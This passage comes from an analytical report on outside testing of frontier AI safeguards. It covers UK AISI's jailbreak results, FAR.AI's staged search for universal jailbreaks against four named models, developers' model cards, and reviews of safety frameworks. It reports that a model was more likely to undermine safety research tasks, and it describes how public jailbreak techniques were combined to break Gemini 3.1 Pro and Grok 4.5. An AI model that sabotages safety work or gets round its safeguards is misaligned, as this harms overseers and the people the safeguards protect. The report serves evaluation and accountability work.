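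A simpler option dates from May 2024, when the parliamentary committee quoted by Wired-Gov called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for pre-release testing. This would require no power over foreign companies, and readers would learn that a tester was missing from an official source rather than from unnamed people talking to a newspaper, as they did in September 2026. The institute may be reluctant to criticise a company whose goodwill it needs for the next model, so a minister or Parliament might be better placed to do the naming.

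## Evidence that does not pass through the tested developer

In most of the cases so far, readers knew what outside testers had found only because the developer told them. Some evidence reaches the public in other ways. UK AISI publishes results pooled across many models, FAR.AI has attacked the released products of four companies and named the companies, and other researchers have compared the developers' documents with one another. This evidence cannot confirm that a particular repair worked, but it can help readers decide whether to believe a developer's general claims about its safeguards.

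### Hours without model names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced answers that broke the developer's policy and were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The fortyfold difference in effort between two models released six months apart comes from two tests on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack against one model, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The need for a new attack matters at least as much as the extra hours, because anyone who came across the public one could have used it.

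In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the institute's researchers reported that, on one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while one for other kinds of harm took about ten minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The researcher called time a "pretty rough metric". Even so, a system card can accurately describe strong biological safeguards on a model that can be jailbroken within minutes on other subjects.

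Outsiders can't match these figures to a system card because the institute gives the hours without naming the models. OpenAI and Anthropic named their models in 2025 but didn't say how long the institute had needed. The model that took seven hours might be ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or something else. If it were Opus 4, readers could compare the seven hours with Anthropic's estimate that the four people who answered every question in its public challenge spent at least 33 hours each. If it were GPT-5, readers would have the measure of effort that OpenAI left out of its September 2025 post.

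Without names, the fortyfold difference is also hard to interpret as progress, because the institute doesn't say whether the same company made both models. If different companies did, part of the difference may reflect how much each one spends on defence. The gap between 30 minutes and five hours, for models from about the same time, is tenfold. If a tenfold gap between companies accounted for part of the fortyfold difference, the remaining improvement over six months would be only fourfold.

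The institute writes that it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare developers. It also depends on those developers for access, and naming the model whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes would have told criminals which one to use.

One pooled result does apply to named products, because the institute's statement about universal jailbreaks has no exceptions. In the talk, the researcher mentions work on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. If the statement covers GPT-5, the institute found a universal jailbreak in some version of it. OpenAI had disclosed a jailbreak that beat every layer of GPT-5's safeguards but hadn't called it universal. The two may be the same attack, or the institute may have found its universal jailbreak in an early version that OpenAI never released to the public.

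The pooled data also suggest that the most capable model is not necessarily the best defended. UK AISI compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

### FAR.AI's attack on four companies' products

FAR.AI did name the models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The researchers used the developers' APIs after release, so they didn't need an early-access agreement and tested the released products rather than prototypes that might differ from them.

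The researchers collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. A jailbreak usually combines several techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand without tailoring them to any particular model.

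The test requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages:

1. Each combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field.
2. The survivors had to work on at least half of 24 new requests in that field.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the field. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them, which is 54 requests.

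An answer counted only if it passed all three automated graders. The first checked that the model had complied, the second that the answer was relevant, and the third that it contained enough of the harmful content the researchers expected.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 18 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5. Of the expert's 500, 231 (46%) worked on Gemini and 385 (77%) on Grok. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

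Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, several months before the other three, but its age is unlikely to explain its result. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resisted everything, even though Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had since overtaken them.

The counts for Gemini and Grok are fairly reliable, since the graders rarely mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one. They missed harmful answers much more often. In a sample of 600 responses that people had also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and about a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of successes on every attack, a biological jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably weren't spread that evenly, because the same graders found ten universal biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. But the counts for Fable 5 and Sol may still leave out a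 few failures.

The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. They rely on Zhu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks only slightly reduce strong models' ability. That finding makes it likely that many of the answers were correct, but it doesn't establish this for Gemini or Grok, because Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models.

### Why UK AISI broke a model that FAR.AI could not

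UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict this, because FAR.AI chose all its attacks in advance. If the safeguards blocked one, the program went on to the next. When the safeguards blocked a UK AISI tester, the tester could read the monitor's reasoning, change the attack and try again.

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out any method that adapts to the target's responses. One example they name is the automated method that UK AISI announced in February 2026. Such a method has to query the live model many times to develop a single attack, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for a survey of this size. They call their test a minimum standard and write that passing it doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

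The two teams also tried to elicit different behavior. FAR.AI scored written answers, with no tools and at most a few scripted follow-up messages, while some of UK AISI's jailbreaks let the model carry out long hacking tasks. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses UK AISI reported.

Even for attacks that don't adapt, random sampling can't rule out a rare weakness. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The expert's failure with 500 better-chosen combinations suggests that the true number is much lower, and it may be zero.

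FAR.AI's test shows that someone who collects techniques from the internet and combines them will probably fail against Fable 5 or Sol. Anthropic had reported a similar result from an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5. FAR.AI reached the same conclusion with many more attacks and published the result itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lacked a test from ordinary accounts, and FAR.AI's test is the closest to one, though FAR.AI didn't adapt its attacks.

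FAR.AI's results don't show whether OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 worked. Nobody has published UK AISI's jailbreak for that model, so FAR.AI would probably have found nothing in GPT-5.5 with or without the repair.

FAR.AI has also dealt with the companies it ranks. It attacked ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, so OpenAI may have prepared for its methods. Before publishing, FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. This is responsible practice, and it gave Google and SpaceXAI a chance to challenge the figures.

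### What Google and SpaceXAI report about outside testing

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did worst on the leaderboard, and their developers also publish the least about outside attacks on their safeguards.

| Model | Outside safeguard testing in the developer's documents | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI and several private testers, with results | 0 | 0 |
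| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI and four unnamed contractors, with results | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unnamed groups tested an early version of its predecessor | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | None reported | 63 | 385 |

Someone who read only the developers' documents could easily rank the companies' safeguards in reverse order. OpenAI admits that a government institute broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, while SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 "stays robust". A company that invests heavily in safeguards has more reason to invite good attackers, and so has more failures to report, though reporting them doesn't make its models safer. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic and OpenAI began to deploy in mid-2025. Four companies are too few to show how much the outside testing contributed.

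Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team" attacked the model by hand. Those teams could still be part of Google, and the card names no outside tester of the safeguards. It gives the results of these attacks only in general terms, for instance that the model's content safety was similar to its predecessor's.

Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarise them. But for details of safeguards, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the report on the previous model, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That report describes tests by unnamed "specialist independent groups", which chose their own methods and tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google considered similar to the final one.

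The findings Google reports from these groups on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks describe how much the model helps. In chemistry and biology, the testers found that it could save trained people time but gave untrained people little benefit, and sometimes made them do worse. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. These results are useful, but they don't show how long it would take to get past the safeguards.

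Google's argument for this emphasis is that Gemini 3.1 Pro falls short of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer acts to prevent it. This older kind of safety argument doesn't depend on the safeguards, and Google describes its safeguards against these dangers as a precaution. FAR.AI's results don't refute the argument, because FAR.AI measured whether the model answered, not whether the answers would be enough to build a weapon.

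The argument leaves little margin for error, however. Google writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can give "highly accurate and actionable information" on these weapons, though without enough detail on the critical stages. In cybersecurity, the model has reached Google's early-warning threshold. Google had assessed that the previous model's cyber safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk. FAR.AI's results, which cover all five fields together, make it harder to accept such an assessment without evidence from outside attackers. Google's policy doesn't guarantee that evidence, since Google DeepMind promises in its *Frontier Safety Framework* to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate".

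SpaceXAI's reporting has varied from model to model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with no system card. By April 2026, the company was reporting some outside testing. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it writes that third-party evaluators, whom it does not name, tested an early version, focusing on catastrophic risk, and attacked the model's refusals as part of their work.

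SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated six days later, mentions no outside test of the safeguards. The company tested the model with its own collection of jailbreaks and reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. A later version of the card gives the same figure, and its safety sections still report no attacks by outside testers.

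FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of the first card's date and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Both results can be accurate, because a low average can include attacks that always work. If seven attacks in a set of 1,000 succeeded every time and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 0.7%. A real attacker would try several and keep using the one that worked.

SpaceXAI's own figures also suggest that its jailbreaks were weak. In a separate test, Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of ordinary harmful requests. With all its safeguards on, it failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology queries and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry queries. Effective jailbreaks should have made it comply clearly more often, but it complied less often under attack than in these tests. The comparison is rough because the company used different requests in each test.

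Part of the explanation may be that SpaceXAI doesn't say exactly what it protected. It writes that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters for subjects such as biological weapons, so it is unclear whether the filters were running on the API that FAR.AI attacked. It also advertises its safeguards as "non-intrusive" and promises never to switch users silently to another model. This appeals to scientists and security professionals whom stricter products would block, but it probably makes the model easier to misuse.

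SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that LatchBio had independently analysed the company's next model, Grok 4.6. On one of LatchBio's test suites, Grok 4.6 did best of all the models tested at refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work. LatchBio published the analysis itself, so readers don't have to rely on SpaceXAI's account. However, recognising a disguised request is only part of resisting a jailbreak, and the result covers only biology, the one field in which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

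### Comparing system cards with one another

Readers who can't attack a model can still examine what its developer wrote. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Without testing the models, the researchers looked at how open the companies were, whether outsiders could verify the claims, and whether the summaries matched the evidence.

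The reviewers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal test software or private evaluation methods. Others need very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable through the public API. The reviewers found similar obstacles at OpenAI and Google. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with others and about contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. But they also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

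According to Simula, the card includes a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula adds that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. The reviewers' sharpest criticism is that Anthropic disclosed these declines quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5.

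On prompt injection, Simula's summary is too simple. In the card's opening pages, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on Gray Swan's outside prompt-injection benchmark. On coding and computer-use safety tests, the model scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Results may have improved on some tests and worsened on others. Still, Anthropic put the record result in the card's summary, which fits the habit Simula describes.

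This kind of review can catch a summary that is more favorable than the results behind it, or a detail that a company has stopped publishing. It would have caught the difference between the opening summary of the GPT-5.6 card and page 77. But the reviewers work with what the developer chose to publish. Even Simula's most damaging example, the UK AISI test, came from Anthropic's own card. If Anthropic had left the test out, comparing documents would probably not have revealed the omission.

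### What developers have promised about outside testing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines companies' promises rather than their results. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how a company will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25% if the framework addresses it partly and with few details, and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

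Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve a lot just by copying each other.

The scores on outside checks of safeguards are among the weakest:

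- **Verifying that the safeguards are good enough:** OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 got 25% each, for processes they can choose not to use. Anthropic got 10% for saying it would seek outside input.
- **Letting outsiders repeat the tests of the safeguards:** Anthropic got 50% for committing to share evaluation materials. OpenAI got 25% for promising to work with outside testers if it thinks this necessary and good testing is available. The other ten got 10% or less.
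- **Letting outside evaluators report freely:** all 12 companies got 0%, because none promises to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

No company sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, which makes later claims about them hard to check. When OpenAI's advisory group found that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, outsiders had no published threshold to compare with UK AISI's results.

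The study has limits that its authors mostly acknowledge. They scored what the frameworks contain, not the quality of the promised processes or whether the companies follow them. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without a model card. Some scores are also out of date, since Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

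Ratings also depend on the criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework contains firmer commitments, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project, considered a wider range of evidence and gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

A company can also score low and still work with outsiders. Anthropic scored 0% on letting evaluators report freely, yet six months later it printed UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 in the institute's own words. OpenAI scored 0% too, but SecureBio, under its own publication terms, published a less favorable account of GPT-5.5 than OpenAI had. Testers with less bargaining power may not get such terms, and a company that hasn't promised access or free publication can withdraw either one before its next release.
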